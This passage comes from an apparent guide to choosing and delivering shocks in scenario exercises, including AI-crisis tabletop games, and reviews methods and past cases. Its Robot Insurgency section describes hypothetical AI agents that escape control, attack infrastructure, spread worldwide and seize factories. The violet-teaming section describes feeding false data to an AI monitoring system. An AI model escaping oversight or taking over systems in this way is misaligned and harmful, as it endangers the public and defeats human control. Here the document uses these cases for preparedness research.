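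A morphological analysis for Finland shows how large the search can become. Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022), in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*, describe a 2017 project for the National Emergency Supply Organization, which has to keep essential services running in a crisis. The project group chose ten drivers with four possible values each, which gives 4¹⁰ combinations, or slightly more than a million. That was too many scenarios to read, so the group judged pairs of values instead. Ten drivers make 45 pairs of drivers, each with 16 pairs of values, so the group needed 720 judgements.

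Software averaged these judgements for each combination and kept the 10,000 most consistent ones. It could then have found the smallest set that included all 40 values, which had four scenarios. But the client wanted five, including some values that might not appear in any of the most consistent combinations. So the group chose five by hand, using a map that placed similar combinations close together.

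Averaging has an advantage over stricter rules that throw out a combination because of one bad pair. For example, fast AI progress during a funding collapse could still be included if the rest of the scenario fitted. Seeve and Vilkkumaa also object to the common two-axis grid because it can produce obvious scenarios and encourage people to think in extremes. But their own rule guarantees only that each value appears in at least one scenario. Including every pairing of values would take at least 16 scenarios when each driver has four values, which is too many for most exercises.

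In *cross-impact balance*, experts instead score how strongly each value of one driver favours each value of another. A scenario passes if every driver has the value that the others favour most. Suppose fast AI progress adds one point to strict regulation, low public trust adds two, and neither adds anything to loose regulation. A scenario that combines fast progress, low trust and loose regulation then fails, because strict regulation scores 3 and loose regulation scores 0.

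Both methods produce settings more easily than shocks, because a future whose parts all support one another contains nothing to upset it. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) adds shock terms to cross-impact balance to test whether consistent scenarios hold up when the world departs from the experts' judgements. A designer without the software can do something similar by placing the same bank failure in several of the futures. If officials respond the same way in each, one of those futures is enough for the exercise.

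*Scenario discovery* starts from a policy. Analysts run a computer model thousands of times with different inputs, mark the runs in which the policy fails, and look for a simple rule that identifies those runs. For the proposed pause in AI development, the rule might be that the pause fails if training costs fall by more than half each year and inspectors visit less than once a month. The designer would then look for an event that creates those conditions. The method grew out of work such as *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003). *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* used computers to compare policies across hundreds to millions of scenarios, looking for policies that did reasonably well in most futures instead of the best policy for one forecast.

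A policy may fail in a thousand computer runs for the same reason, so a designer needs scenarios that differ from each other as well as ones in which the policy fails. In *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*, Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016) use both criteria to choose a few scenarios from a large number of runs. Using both seems right for shocks too, because a set of very different events is no use if none of them would change a decision.

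It also helps to search for the whole set at once, as the example of the two cyberattacks suggests. Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario search*, did this for a simple model of a city in which people move if too few of their neighbours are like them. Their method found more diverse, plausible and comprehensive sets than three alternatives, including the usual grid, but it was designed to do well on those three qualities. They did not test whether anyone would make better decisions with the sets.

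People still have to decide what counts as the best set. In *Generating sets of diverse and plausible scenarios through approximated multivariate normal distributions*, Aalto, Kuosa and Stucki (2025) note that researchers have proposed many ways to make the final selection but have no widely established criteria. Their method needs far fewer judgements, because people put each driver on a continuous scale and estimate how closely each pair moves together. Ten drivers would need 45 of these estimates instead of 720 judgements, but for advanced AI the estimates would be guesses.

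### One story for each ending

Participants in an exercise live through a series of events, so the designer needs more than a list of final conditions. Polyscene, the scenario-writing software by Abdelwahed and colleagues, also supplies the events that lead to those conditions. Its user lists the actors, each actor's goals and the permitted events. Each event has conditions that must hold before it can occur, and changes something when it does. The user also describes the present situation, picks the drivers that matter and limits the number of events in a story.

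The software then looks for stories that make sense under these rules. Each action must serve the actor's own aims, respond to another actor, or prepare for a later action that does one of these. Events must also connect with one another. If two stories leave the drivers with the same values, the software treats them as the same outcome and keeps only one. In a simplified version of Shell's problem with up to three events, it found two stories. In one, war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel, and the oil producers impose an embargo. In the other, the producers' cartel splits and the American economy grows.

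Abdelwahed and colleagues tried the software on a harder problem by running a *hindcast*, which builds scenarios from what people knew at a past date and compares them with later events. They described relations between China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States as of 1 January 2021, using the previous week's news reports and other records. They allowed 65 kinds of event, from public statements to military attacks, and limited each story to five events. Each of the 15 pairs of countries can be at war or at peace, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible outcomes, and the software could reach eight of them.

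Five pairs of countries were at war in at least one of the eight stories: Russia and Ukraine, Russia and the United States, Iran and Ukraine, Iran and the United States, and Iran and Israel. Three of these pairs did fight by the start of 2026. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Iran and Israel attacked each other in 2024 and 2025, and the United States and Iran exchanged strikes in June 2025. None of the ten pairs that the software left at peace in every story went to war.

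Picking five of the 15 pairs at random would have included all three actual wars only about 2% of the time. A fairer comparison starts from the researchers' own data, which already classed seven pairs as hostile or tense on the starting date. All three wars came from those seven, and picking five of them at random would have caught all three wars 29% of the time. The software improved on the starting data by leaving out wars between China and the United States and between Russia and Israel, a more modest achievement than the headline result suggests.

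The limit of five events also excluded some important combinations. The war between Russia and Ukraine overlapped with both other wars, but none of the eight stories contained such an overlap. With seven events, the software reached 11 outcomes, including one in which Russia fights Ukraine while Iran fights the United States. A designer who wants several crises at once therefore has to allow longer stories, which need more computation and more of the participants' time.

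Abdelwahed and colleagues also applied the software to manufacturers and a refiner that depend on four shipping routes. For a European manufacturer that receives parts through the Suez Canal, the software found three outcomes: the canal closes, ships take another route, or both. Both happened in March 2021, when the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the canal and some ships went around Africa. Ships also took another route from December 2023, when shipping lines avoided the Red Sea because of attacks.

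The software did not find factory stoppages, the consequence that mattered most to manufacturers. In January 2024, Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin stopped production at European plants because parts and materials were late. In the software's model, a factory stops only after six events: a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from its stock of parts. Abdelwahed and colleagues suggest that the software could reach a stoppage if it were allowed more events. But with seven events it still found only the same three outcomes, so the limit on events may not be the only obstacle.

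Even the stories that matched real events often gave the wrong cause. In one of the software's stories, ships avoid the Suez Canal because of a blockage that the authorities later clear, but in reality ships avoided it because of attacks. In another, Ukraine asks Iran for help against Russia, whereas in reality Iran supplied Russia with drones. Such errors matter little to a manufacturer that only wants to know how much stock to keep, but they matter more in an exercise, because participants would respond to attacks on ships by considering naval escorts, which would not help with a ship stuck in a canal.

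### How much hindsight went into Polyscene's test

Abdelwahed and colleagues carried out the test in 2026, when they knew what had happened, and they present it as an illustration rather than a standalone test. The biggest concern is the choice of countries. They don't explain why they picked these six, and the five other than China are exactly the countries that fought the three wars. Somebody choosing in January 2021 might have included India and Pakistan, or Armenia and Azerbaijan, which had just fought a war.

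The choice of shipping routes raises the same suspicion. Almost any list of important routes would include the Suez Canal, the Panama Canal and the Strait of Hormuz, but it would include the port of Baltimore only if the person writing it knew that a ship had destroyed a bridge there in March 2024 and closed the port. But none of the predicted outcomes for Hormuz happened in the period, so the researchers did not choose only routes that later had trouble.

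The lists of permitted events look less suspicious. The war events come from a classification of political news published in 2002, and the shipping events from research published before 2021. The shipping list also omits carrying containers across Panama by rail, which one shipping line did in 2024. Someone adding later events would probably have included it. But the researchers wrote the conditions for each event themselves, and those conditions largely determine which wars are possible. For shipping, they used the *Ever Given* incident to set the level at which a route counts as closed, so they don't count that case as a success.

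For a fairer test, the researchers could keep the same events and rules but run the software for a hundred randomly chosen groups of six countries, instead of picking the countries themselves. They could then count both the wars it found and the false alarms. Publishing a set of scenarios now and checking it in five years would also help.

Using Polyscene for advanced AI would require even more choices, because there is no established classification of AI events. The actors might be two governments, three AI companies and a court. If the list of permitted events doesn't let a lender withdraw its money, no company will go bankrupt, however many stories the software examines. The designer would still benefit from seeing which endings the listed events can produce, since a team that writes stories by hand may stop after the first few.

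### The axes nobody chose

The main objection to all these methods is that a set of shocks can vary on the chosen axes and still be very uniform on others. The four shocks in the first example differ in origin, speed and clarity, but all four are bad news, and none requires officials to negotiate with a foreign government. Participants could finish the exercise without facing a tempting opportunity or a diplomatic dispute.

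This is likely to happen even without any bias. Suppose ten other yes-or-no axes matter to the decision, and each shock is equally likely to fall on either side of each axis. The chance that four shocks all fall on the same side of a particular axis is

2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8.

If the axes are independent, the chance that this happens on at least one of the ten is

1 − (7/8)¹⁰ ≈ 0.74,

or about 74%. Real designers don't choose at random, and people with similar habits and fears will produce more sameness than this.

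The scenarios in the library of AI crises are somewhat alike in this way. Mengesha and colleagues preferred severe scenarios and, where possible, those with a clear trigger or tangible harm, because it is easier to say when such a crisis begins and when a government could intervene. These choices are sensible for planning an emergency response, but they make the library less useful for studying a mild problem that nobody notices for three years, even if its scenarios cover every combination of the chosen axes.

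Mengesha and colleagues reply that fixed axes make a bias visible without removing it. This is an advantage over an ordinary list of events, which is hard to argue with because it has no stated principle. With fixed axes, a critic can see that severity is not among them and ask for milder cases. But this helps only if somebody outside the team looks for what is missing.

The designer can check the finished set by judging it on axes that weren't used to build it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) collects many such axes from earlier work, including how severe the harm is, how far it spreads, whether it can be reversed, whether it recurs and how long it takes. A colleague who doesn't know the original axes could pick five and mark where each shock falls on them. If every shock falls on the same side of an axis, the designer can decide whether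 that matters.

Often the designer can correct the problem without losing the original coverage, because many events fit the same code. They could replace the cuts in safety testing with a welcome change that is also gradual, clear and inside the AI industry. For example, AI companies could find a cheap way to make their models far more reliable, until hospitals press the ministry to let the models treat patients unsupervised. The designer could also replace the bank failure with a foreign government's sudden ban on exports of a metal that chipmakers need, which has the same code but brings in diplomats.

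The shocks in a set can share some features without harm, and trying to vary every feature would leave no room for events that matter to the sponsor. If all four shocks involve American AI companies, a British hospital may not care, because it would do the same if the company were French. A defence ministry probably would care, since it might have no influence over a foreign company in a crisis. The designer can test this by changing only the company's nationality and asking whether participants would act differently. If they would, nationality should be one of the axes, even if that means dropping one that looked more interesting.

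## Timing and delivering shocks during an exercise

A designer who has chosen a shock still has to decide what participants will hear, who will tell them and when. Suppose the shock is a failure of the AI model that hospitals use to check prescriptions. If the facilitator announces that a software bug has disabled the model, participants will discuss how to repair it. If a hospital manager instead phones to report that the model is refusing requests, and the explanation arrives an hour later, participants first have to act without knowing the cause.

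### The master scenario events list

American emergency planners record such choices in a *master scenario events list*, a timetable of what organisers will send participants and what they expect participants to do. FEMA, the US disaster agency, provides the official guidance in its *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020). The programme is still running, and a Federal Register notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), invited comments on its documentation.

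Besides ordinary injects, the list includes *contingency injects*, which staff hold in reserve in case participants fail to do something important, and *expected actions*, which are things the organisers think participants will do. One person manages the list and decides whether to release the contingency injects. Other staff sit in a "simulation cell" and phone or email participants, playing people and organisations that are not taking part.

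FEMA intends the list for exercises in which staff carry out their real tasks, and suggests a facilitator's guide for discussions. But the list's columns are just as useful for a tabletop exercise. Here is a complete entry for the hospital example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event number | 7 |
| Scenario time | Tuesday, 07:40 |
| Type | Inject |
| Delivery | Phone call |
| From | Duty engineer at the AI company, played by exercise staff |
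| To | Duty officer at the health ministry |
| Summary | Hospital AI model refuses requests, cause unknown |
| Message | "Since 05:15 our model has refused about a third of requests from hospitals, including prescription checks. We can't rule out a break-in. We could return every hospital to last month's version by noon, but we might destroy evidence of what went wrong. Should we do it?" |
| Expected action | By 08:10, somebody with the authority to do so answers the company and tells hospitals how to check prescriptions in the meantime |
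| Objective | Show that the ministry can make and announce a decision about a failing AI system within 30 minutes, without knowing the cause |
| Notes | Record who decides and when. If nobody has decided by 08:10, release event 8, in which a hospital director threatens to cancel all operations |

The expected action is the hardest part to write. In a sample list from the official *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) Course* (2022), a fire department radios the Red Cross about tornado damage, and the expected action is to "identify ways to address the needs and to support response". Almost any reply would satisfy that. A better example in FEMA's guidance is an objective that requires city staff to issue a public alert within 15 minutes of learning about a chemical spill.

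The hospital entry sets a deadline but doesn't specify whether the ministry should agree to the older version. Leaving this open suits a system exploration game, but an evaluation game would need a right answer, taken from the ministry's own plan.

Participants may also act before the list expects them to. FEMA advises noting the time and letting them continue. The Massachusetts *Master Scenario Events List (MSEL) Inject Form* has separate spaces for the expected and actual times, which makes such differences easy to find afterwards.

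### Four ways to trigger an event

A *scheduled* event arrives at a fixed time, whatever participants are doing. Because every group gets the same message at the same time, a designer can compare their responses. But the event may come too late to matter. If a group has moved its hospitals to paper records by 07:40, the engineer's call will test very little.

A *conditional* event depends on what has happened so far. For example, staff make the hospital director's call only if nobody has decided by 08:10. The call gives a slow group another chance to face the decision, and the group's need for it is itself a finding. It also makes groups harder to compare, because slow groups get more information than fast ones.

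Organisers use dice or a computer to determine whether a *random* event occurs, as Intelligence Rising does for many outcomes. Participants can't guess what will happen from what the organisers seem to want, so they have to prepare for several possibilities. However, the event may never occur. If it has a one-in-six chance in each of four games, the chance that it occurs in none of them is (5/6)⁴, or about 48%. A designer who needs to see how people respond to an event should schedule it and use chance only to decide which groups receive it.

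A *participant-caused* event follows from the group's own decisions, like the concerns that new products trigger in Intelligence Rising. For example, if officials order hospitals to stop using the model, the facilitator might report that laboratories can't sort their blood samples because they relied on it too. Such an event can reveal a weakness that the group's plan has created. But different groups will face different events, and the facilitator has to invent the consequences, often in a hurry. The facilitator can prepare by working out what would follow from the three or four most obvious decisions.

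### RAND's Robot Insurgency

Robot Insurgency, one of RAND's Day After exercises, achieves a lot with two scheduled events. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes it as a two-hour exercise for 10 to 16 participants that requires no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with many groups. Participants play the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who chairs their meeting. The story is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's.

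In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, participants learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories, and nobody knows what they want. Participants recommend new actions, and the facilitator asks them to reconsider their recommendations from the first turn.

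RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In every run, participants' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If they suspected an AI agent, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks.

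The United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time. Participants therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. If they had learned in the first briefing that the AI agents were responsible, they would have had much less reason to look for such steps. RAND withheld the attacker's identity for half the exercise, which led participants to separate the actions that depended on it from those that didn't.

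Repeating the exercise also brought out ideas that a single group would have missed. Only two groups discussed how the public might react, and they disagreed about whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines. Only one group pointed out that the AI agents had probably compromised the phone and internet connections needed to organise a response.

Four runs can't show how common a response would be among officials in general. All four groups wanted better ways to identify an attacker, but even if only half of all similar groups wanted this, four out of four would want it one time in 16. The script also made this result more likely, because participants had to consider who was responsible without being told.

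Differences between the runs are hard to interpret too. Twelve of the 14 people in the first group were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. Nine of the 12 in the third group were junior analysts, while all 11 in the fourth were current or former government staff or senior officials. RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the proposed actions as it went along, to sharpen the discussion. That is sensible when the aim is to collect ideas, but if the fourth group had been more cautious than the third, nobody could have told whether the participants or the changes were responsible.

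All four groups also got the same answer in the second turn. Participants described what they would do if China were responsible, but none of them had to do it. A group that received proof of Chinese guilt might have found confrontation less attractive than it had seemed in theory. Because RAND wrote the second turn in advance, the exercise couldn't test whether any of the groups' first-turn recommendations would have stopped the agents from spreading.

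Smith and colleagues write that participants in future runs may be able to identify the attacker quickly, or may face the same attack on better-protected infrastructure. Comparing those runs with the original version could show whether either improvement would change what officials do.

### Ambiguity, detail and pace

RAND left out the culprit on purpose, but designers also leave gaps by accident, and participants can't tell which gaps are deliberate. The tornado message in the official course gives two totals for affected buildings, 84 and 16, apparently by mistake. Participants might spend ten minutes trying to reconcile them without learning anything about disaster relief.

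A recent workshop illustrates both the drawback and the benefit of gaps. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (Batalis, Connors and colleagues, 2026) describes the workshop, a pilot of *violet teaming*, which combines looking for ways to misuse a technology (red teaming) and ways to defend against misuse (blue teaming), and considers the people and institutions around the technology. Groups of four or five experts first proposed AI tools for monitoring the environment for any germ that might cause disease, including unknown ones. They then played attackers deciding whether to use those tools to cause harm. In the last session, they played officials who had to introduce the tools safely.

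The organisers had left some details of the attackers' session unspecified, so groups sometimes spent time debating what to focus on. But these open discussions also produced the most original ideas, including possibilities that the organisers had not imagined. The groups found that these particular AI tools would only complicate an attacker's work, although commentators often worry that AI will help people design biological weapons. A more promising plan for an attacker was to feed the monitoring system false data, so that a wave of false alarms would hide a real attack or destroy trust in the system.

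Batalis and colleagues suggest open scenarios for generating ideas and more specific ones for testing a particular plan or comparing groups. This seems right, although it relies on the organisers' impressions of a single workshop, and they didn't run a second one with a more detailed script.

A designer can get some of both benefits by leaving open only what participants would be unsure of in reality. At 07:40 officials wouldn't know whether someone had sabotaged the hospital model, but they would know whether hospitals keep paper records. The organisers need to know more than the participants. FEMA's guidance recommends a "ground truth" document, which lists the details that must stay the same throughout an exercise. Without one, two staff members might give different answers when participants ask whether hospitals abroad have the same problem.

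Pace determines how much of this detail people can use. If briefings and the final review take up 30 minutes of a two-hour exercise, ten participants have nine minutes each to speak, and 16 have less than six. A third shock would leave them little time to disagree. In the tornado example, the first two reports go out a minute apart. That may be a fair test of whether an emergency centre can keep up, but it would be a poor way to find out what officials think about an unfamiliar problem.

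More time doesn't necessarily solve this. One person played both the AI Futures Project's exercise, which took over six hours, and a similar 90-minute game, and felt they had learned about as much from the shorter one. In both games, they wished they could trust the simulated world to respond accurately to players' inventive strategies, but the person running the game had to improvise rulings quickly.

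Improvised rulings matter most for events that participants cause. If a player publishes a model's weights, the facilitator may have two minutes to decide who downloads them, what those people can do with them and how governments react. Experts could spend weeks on any of these questions. A language model can rule faster, but its ruling may be just as arbitrary. Facilitators can give a range of outcomes, or pause while the group discusses what would probably happen. They should also write down every improvised ruling, so that nobody later mistakes it for a finding of the exercise.

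### When participants surprise the organisers

Sometimes a participant produces a shock that the organisers didn't want. The best-known case is Millennium Challenge 2002, an American military exercise that cost $250 million, according to the National Security Archive (2024). It was meant to assess new methods for winning a war quickly. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* states that Congress had required the exercise and that more than 13,500 military personnel took part, using both real and simulated forces. The American side was called Blue, and the Marine general Paul Van Riper led the opposing side, Red, playing the rogue commander of forces in a Gulf country.

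Van Riper's report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), became public in 2024 after an 11-year effort to declassify it. It recounts how Blue moved ships into the Gulf, issued demands with a deadline and rebuffed Red's attempts to negotiate. Van Riper decided that war was coming and struck first. Red attacked from commercial ships and by other unconventional means, and defeated the simulated American battle group in ten minutes.

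The organisers then ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship. According to Van Riper, they had worked backwards from the smallest fleet that would let Blue continue. From 29 July, the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave instructions directly to Red's staff. Red had to switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could find and bomb them. When Blue couldn't gather enough troops to capture four islands, the organisers had Red surrender two. When Blue couldn't find Red's commander, they supplied his location every day until Blue killed him as planned. They also refused to use two events from their master scenario events list, in which Blue would have lost a transport aircraft and a refuelling aircraft.

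Van Riper called the exercise "rigged", but General Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, explained the organisers' decisions at a Pentagon briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). The real ships had to stay in permitted training lanes near the shore, and the software had moved the simulated fleet to match. This put the fleet within sight of Red, although the navy would normally have fought from beyond the horizon. Staff had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences because these kept firing at commercial traffic.

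The schedule was another constraint. The large transport planes were available for only 36 hours, so real troops couldn't wait for simulated chemical weapons to disperse. If the exercise had ended with the loss of the fleet, thousands of people would have missed their training, and most of the new methods would have gone untested.

Van Riper's report partly answers the point about faulty defences. Staff had found that Blue's simulated missiles couldn't shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. When a retired naval officer removed every hit by such missiles from the results, Blue's losses fell by only one ship. This correction didn't account for the fleet's position close to shore, so the scale of the defeat remains doubtful.

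The organisers learned from the attack about a weakness in Blue's intelligence. Major General Cash, who directed the experiments, could see both sides and knew the attack was coming. Blue's commander sensed it too, but Blue's staff did not, although they were testing a new intelligence method that should have alerted them. Cash admitted that the method had failed, and Kernan said that its tools were not ready. But according to The Spokesman-Review, the official final report called the loss of an entire carrier group only "moderately unsuccessful".

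Resetting the game was therefore reasonable, but it limited what the organisers could conclude. Their final report describes the exercise as the most realistic assessment of the new methods so far. That description is hard to accept for the period after 29 July, when Red followed orders that helped Blue. Kernan denied that anyone had decided the results in advance, and that may be true, but Blue's victory was still scripted and so isn't evidence that the new methods worked.

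Organisers can keep a surprising result and still finish the programme by stopping the clock, recording the result and announcing a second game with a new starting position. Kernan noted that this is easy in a pure simulation, where staff can change a setting and run it again. It is even easier in a tabletop exercise. If participants in an AI exercise shut down every large data centre in the first turn, but the second turn needs those data centres running, the facilitator can record that the shutdown might have worked, then ask the group to imagine that the order came a day too late.

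### Testing an inject

To check whether an inject changed anyone's plans, the organisers can ask participants to write down privately, before it arrives, what they would decide and how sure they are, then ask the same questions at the end. In the earlier example of a health ministry choosing between one AI supplier and two, the inject might be a court ban on one company's model. Written answers are better evidence than a lively discussion because they guard against hindsight bias and record the views of participants who stayed silent.

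But people may change their minds because a colleague persuades them or they have had another hour to think. To isolate the inject's effect, a designer needs some groups that don't receive it. Suppose the designer recruits ten groups and pairs those with similar experience. In each pair, a coin toss decides which group hears about the court ban, and the other gets an equally long memo about something routine.

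Suppose support for using two suppliers rises from 30% to 60% in the groups that hear about the ban, and from 30% to 45% in the others. The estimated effect of the inject is

(60 − 30) − (45 − 30) = 15 percentage points,

which is only half of the change in the groups that received it.

The designer should count groups instead of individuals, because members of a group influence one another. Even if the inject had no effect, the group that received it would change more than its partner in all five pairs about one time in 32. With two pairs, the most RAND's four groups could have formed, this would happen one time in four.

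Some sponsors won't want any of their officials to miss an important event. In that case, half the groups can hear about the ban before they make their decision and the other half afterwards. Everyone then gets to discuss it, and the designer can still compare the decisions.

A changed plan may also be worse, so people who don't know which groups heard about the ban should judge the results. If the plans stay the same, participants may have had a sound plan from the start, or they may not have realised that the ban applied to their hospitals. The designer can check by asking them to explain the message in their own words.

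## What later events show about past choices of shocks

A trial with paired groups can show within a day whether an inject changed a plan. Finding out whether the new plan was good takes years, and few people go back to check. Those who do usually check only whether the imagined event happened.

### More than a hit rate

The climate researchers Hulme and Dessai distinguish three kinds of success for scenarios, which the European Environment Agency summarises. A scenario has predictive success if the future turns out as its writers envisaged, decision success if decisions based on it hold up, and learning success if people took part and learned something. For a shock, it helps to ask whether the event happened, whether its consequences resembled those in the scenario, and whether the exercise improved a decision.

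A scenario can match the consequences of a later event without matching the event itself. For example, officials might rehearse a solar storm that cuts off the monitoring of data centres, and a strike by inspectors might later have the same effect. Even if a real solar storm did occur, the exercise would not be a success if officials had filed the results and forgotten them.

A hit rate, the share of imagined events that happened, measures only the first of these. It suits forecasts better than scenarios. State of AI Report's *Predictions* grades annual forecasts about AI, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses out of 69. Even for forecasts, a hit rate of 48% could be excellent or poor, depending on how likely the events seemed beforehand.

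A good designer should expect shocks to have a low hit rate. If an exercise contains four independent shocks, each with a 5% chance of happening within five years, the chance that none happens is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. The designer could raise the hit rate by replacing them with a new model release and a small data leak, but participants would learn less. An exercise can also lower its own hit rate. If a company rehearses its response to a theft, improves its security and stops the thieves, the theft counts as a miss.

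Designers often answer critics by saying that a scenario was never a prediction, which is a fair reply when one imagined bankruptcy didn't occur but a much weaker one after a long run of misses. If designers used 100 independent shocks that they thought had a 5% chance each, and none happened, their sense of what is plausible would probably be wrong, because the chance of that result would be only about 0.6%. The reply also doesn't excuse a false belief about how the world works, such as how long it takes to build a chip factory, or a whole field's omission of an event that many people could have thought of.

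### Reviews of older scenarios

The European Environment Agency's 2009 review covered 52 works that evaluate scenarios. Some of these works checked whether scenario writers had included any shocks.

In 1999, a US commission led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman examined 20 scenario studies of national security. All of them tended to extend current concerns and rarely considered developments that would have startled their readers. Five followed Shell's method very closely and six used variants of it, so using the method did not prevent this problem. The commission's own main report correctly warned of large terrorist attacks on the United States, but the attacks of September 2001 still succeeded, which shows that a correct warning does not always lead to better decisions.

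Ten months before those attacks, Tangredi (2000), a naval officer, made a similar comparison for American defence planners in *All Possible Wars?*. Tangredi compared 36 studies of the period from 2001 to 2025, identified 16 points on which most of them agreed and nine with no clear majority view, and checked these against more than 300 other sources. Tangredi combined the points of agreement into a single baseline scenario and listed wild cards and dissenting views separately, as possibilities that planners should hedge against.

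Keeping the baseline and the wild cards in separate lists makes the baseline easy to see and attack, but also makes it easy for a busy planner to adopt the baseline and skip the wild cards. Tangredi remarks that many of the studies' writers took little interest in earlier work. Copying may therefore explain less of their agreement than it does of the agreement among AI scenarios, although they could still have shared the assumptions of their time.

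Van Notten and colleagues looked for *discontinuities*, meaning sharp breaks with past trends, in 22 scenario studies and found them in only 11. Seven of these studies aimed to raise awareness, and four aimed to show an audience where it could influence the future. Ten of the 11 relied on group discussion and qualitative judgement instead of a formal procedure, and none of the studies based on computer models contained a discontinuity. A designer who wants shocks should therefore be wary of using a model of past trends to choose them. But Van Notten and colleagues didn't test whether the discontinuities were useful, so the review doesn't show whether the 11 studies that included them prepared anyone better than the other 11 did.

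*Global Discontinuity* (2023) finds the same preference for continuity in scenarios about the world's environment and society. The writers of the IPCC's emissions scenarios of 2000, for example, explicitly excluded "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios. The article gives four explanations:

- Many scenario writers believe that change is gradual, or that shocks average out over time.
- Scientists are reluctant to speculate.
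- Governments take part in many of the studies, and cautious officials from different countries have to agree on the result.
- The usual computer models rely on smooth equations fitted to the past.

These explanations come from the researchers' experience rather than from a test, but they lead to different remedies. Better software would help with the last one but would not make officials less nervous. Designers of AI exercises are less likely to be held back by scientific caution, since many of them expect enormous change. But when everyone involved expects the same change, rapid progress becomes the baseline, and the break from it that they neglect is a long stall.

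*Global Discontinuity* goes too far when it calls continuity arguably the least plausible future. That may be right over a century, but many trends continue over the two or three years that many AI exercises cover. The paper's observation that COVID-19 prompted a wave of pandemic scenarios is more useful. Those scenarios came too late to help with COVID-19. Similarly, after September 2001, the American government filled most of its planning scenarios with terrorist attacks. When people add shocks to their scenarios, they often choose one that has just happened.

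### Do organisations that use scenarios perform better?

The European Environment Agency found one study that compared the performance of companies with and without scenario planning. Phelps and colleagues (2001) surveyed two British industries. Of the 28 water companies, 22 replied, and all but five of those used scenarios. Those that used scenarios tended to have rising returns on capital but worsening customer service, and the statistical evidence was weak. Among roughly 2,000 information technology consultancies, the researchers found 104 that used scenarios and compared 50 of them with 50 that didn't. The consultancies that used scenarios had higher profits and returns on capital.

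The review's main text describes these findings as a benefit in both industries, which overstates the result for the water companies. The result for consultancies is clearer, but it is still a correlation. A profitable firm can spare the time for scenarios, and a capable manager may both use scenarios and run the firm well for other reasons. The consultancies that used scenarios also reported better internal efficiency, which surprised Phelps and colleagues because scenarios deal with the world outside the firm. This supports the second explanation, since generally good management would explain both the use of scenarios and the efficiency.

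Groves and colleagues (2008) ran workshops with managers and elected officials of a southern California water agency and presented uncertainty about climate change in three ways: as traditional scenarios, as probabilities, and as the results of scenario discovery, a computer search for conditions in which a plan fails. Participants found the traditional scenarios easiest to understand and explain, but said they gave less of the information needed for planning. They rated the scenarios from the computer search most useful for comparing plans but hardest to explain. A designer could reasonably use the computer search to choose a shock and then present it as a plain story. These findings are participants' opinions, and the workshops could not show whether the agency later managed its water better.

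Good evidence is scarce partly because organisations seldom collect it. A 1997 study of seven leading foresight programmes found that their effects were very hard to measure. The programmes therefore treated support from senior people and public recognition as signs of success, although a programme can have both without changing a decision. The European Environment Agency found no study that followed organisations after a scenario exercise to test whether they had chosen strategies that worked in more futures.

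A randomised study could test whether an exercise improves how organisations handle real failures. Suppose 60 hospitals want an exercise about AI failures but the organisers can run only 30 this year. They could choose the 30 hospitals at random, then compare how the two groups handle real software failures over the next two years. Software failures are common enough to count, so this study would be much more likely to find a difference than one that waited for a single catastrophe.

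### British plans for pandemic flu

COVID-19 was a rare test of a government's choice of shock, because pandemic flu had long topped the UK's risk register. Whether that choice was a good one depends on how we judge success.

Covid-19 was a pandemic, but not the influenza pandemic that the register had described. Whether the register counts as having anticipated it depends on whether the scoring rule accepts any pandemic or requires the right virus. Even though lockdowns and vaccines held the death toll down, it was far above officials' estimate for a new infectious disease and well within the range they had expected for flu. Planners would therefore have prepared better for the size of the emergency by using the flu estimate, even though it was for the wrong disease.

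The way the disease spread caused more trouble. Flu planners had overlooked spread by people without symptoms, which asking the sick to stay at home could not prevent. They had also assumed that nobody could stop a pandemic virus once it had begun to spread. Exercise Cygnus, the national rehearsal in 2016, opened in the seventh week of an outbreak that was expected to infect up to half the population. Ministers therefore practised coping with overwhelmed hospitals, but not the earlier decisions about closing borders, tracing contacts or ordering people to stay at home, which turned out to be among the hardest of 2020. The organisers might have exposed this gap by keeping the same virus and starting the exercise six weeks earlier in the outbreak.

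Some preparations still helped. After Cygnus, officials drafted emergency legislation for a flu pandemic, which became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020. The government had also stockpiled masks and gloves, which protect staff against more than one virus, though far too few. Its antiviral flu drugs did not work against a coronavirus. This pattern fits the idea of proxies, because preparations for a consequence, such as a shortage of staff or legal powers, helped even though the cause was different, while preparations for a particular virus did not.

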